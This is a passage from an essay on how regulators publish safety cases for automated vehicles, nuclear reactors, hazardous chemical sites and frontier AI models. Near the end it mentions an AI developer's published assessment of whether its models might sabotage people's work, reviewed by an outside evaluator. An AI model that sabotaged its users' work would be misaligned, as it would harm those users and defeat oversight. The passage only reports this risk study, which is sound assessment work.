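When only the verdict on a safety case is published, the public relies entirely on the assessor. Under AV STEP, NHTSA planned to publish its decision letter, including the conditions of participation, and the industry standards that an independent assessor found the vehicles fully met. It did not list the safety case among the items to be published. It also warned that acceptance would not be "an assurance of safety".

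AV STEP had a good answer to software updates. An independent assessor would decide whether each significant change materially affected the earlier assessment of the safety case. If the change did, the company would need NHTSA's written approval; otherwise it would give seven days' notice. An assessor can do this far more quickly than the public can read a revised safety case. But outsiders cannot check a verdict given without reasons, and the experiment in which two reviewers found mostly different flaws suggests that one assessor will miss many flaws.

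None of these designs fully protects candour. Supervised access and a published verdict come closest because they keep doubts out of the public document, but a court could still order the release of those doubts.

### Nuclear reactors

In Britain, the public can read a redacted safety case for a new nuclear reactor design and the regulator's assessment of it. Under the Generic Design Assessment, regulators examine a design before anyone builds it at a particular site. The reactor company posts its safety submissions on a website, leaving out commercial secrets and details that could help an attacker. Anyone can comment, and the company has to reply. The Office for Nuclear Regulation also publishes its assessments, including the issues it wants the company to resolve.

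The assessment takes years. For the Chinese-designed UK HPR1000 reactor, it ran from January 2017 to February 2022, which gave outsiders time to read and object. A developer that updates its software every few weeks couldn't wait that long, but the same sequence would work for cars, with the argument published first, then the comments, then the decision.

The regulators found the best-known fault themselves. In 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators announced that the control and safety systems of the EPR, a French reactor, were not independent enough of each other, so one failure might have disabled both. The designers added a non-computerised backup to the British version. It's harder to name a serious fault that a member of the public found first, so the British experience is stronger evidence for the value of a capable regulator than for the value of public review. Publication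 did let people see what the regulators had found and how the company responded.

Britain is less open about reactors that are already running. The regulator publishes reports explaining major decisions, but operators don't routinely publish their safety cases.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) puts much of each reactor's licensing file, including safety analysis reports, in a public online library. A company that wants to keep something confidential usually submits a confidential version, a public version, and a sworn statement explaining why the information should be withheld. The NRC can reject the claim. Even if the information is a trade secret, the agency can weigh the public's need to know against the harm to the company. People entitled to take part in a licensing hearing can sometimes see the confidential version under a protective order.

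American outsiders have found important faults. In 1971 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the government's own experiments to argue that the evidence for reactors' emergency cooling systems was too weak. The public hearings that followed produced more than 20,000 pages of transcript and revealed that some government engineers shared the doubts. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, tightened the rules at the end of 1973. This is probably the best precedent for publishing safety evidence, though the critics were physicists and engineers who had a lot of time and help from people inside the national laboratories.

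The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reduced public access to its documents after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It took its whole website offline that October and restored it in stages. In October 2004 it closed its online library to the public again while staff looked for sensitive documents. Some of this was reasonable, since a reactor's safety analysis can show a saboteur which equipment to destroy.

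Security can also become an excuse for secrecy. In 2012 Richard Perkins, an NRC engineer who had led a study of what would happen to reactors if upstream dams failed, complained to the agency's inspector general that staff had blacked out parts of the study to avoid embarrassment. The NRC maintained that the redactions protected security. Both explanations could be true, because a dam that would flood a reactor is both a hazard to people living nearby and a target. Someone outside the agency and the company needs to be able to check such redactions.

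### Chemical sites in Europe

The EU's Seveso III Directive requires operators of the most hazardous industrial sites to write a safety report. Basic facts, such as the main hazards and what to do in an accident, must always be available online. People can also request the full report. If it contains confidential material, they can receive an amended version, such as a non-technical summary, which must at least describe the major hazards in general terms and their possible effects on health and the environment.

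These rules combine redaction and abridgement and have the weaknesses of both. A resident learns that a site could release a toxic cloud, but may not be able to check the operator's estimate of the cloud's size.

France tightened access to information about industrial sites after attackers struck two of them in the summer of 2015. Under a 2017 government instruction, officials publish some information online, let people with a legitimate interest, such as a site's neighbours, consult some of it under controlled conditions, and withhold the rest. In September 2019, a fire at the Lubrizol chemical plant in Rouen covered part of the city in black smoke. Residents waited five days for a list of the products that had burned, which made it harder for them to trust the authorities.

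There are few clear examples of a resident finding a fault in one of these safety reports. Some faults would be difficult for almost anyone to find. Before the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, operators and regulators treated a large pool of burning fuel as the worst realistic accident at such sites. At Buncefield, petrol overflowed from a tank and formed a huge cloud of vapour, which exploded. Publishing the safety report would have prevented this only if a reader had known more about vapour clouds than the specialists did.

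### Advanced AI models

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers of advanced AI models to publish part of their safety reasoning. They must publish their general approach to catastrophic risk and, by the time they release a new model, summaries of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators were involved. They can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

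In the EU, developers that have signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes longer arguments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 commits it to regular risk reports, which it can redact. In a 2025 pilot, it published a report on whether its models might sabotage people's work, along with a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. METR had a detailed argument to criticise rather than only a conclusion, as did the outsiders who found new concerns in DeepMind's safety case.

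The Californian law requires AI developers to publish a summary of their risk assessment when they launch an advanced chatbot, but they can do so on the day of release, which leaves no time for objections. The state's rules for cars require even less, since a company that launches a robotaxi can wait until somebody files a records request.
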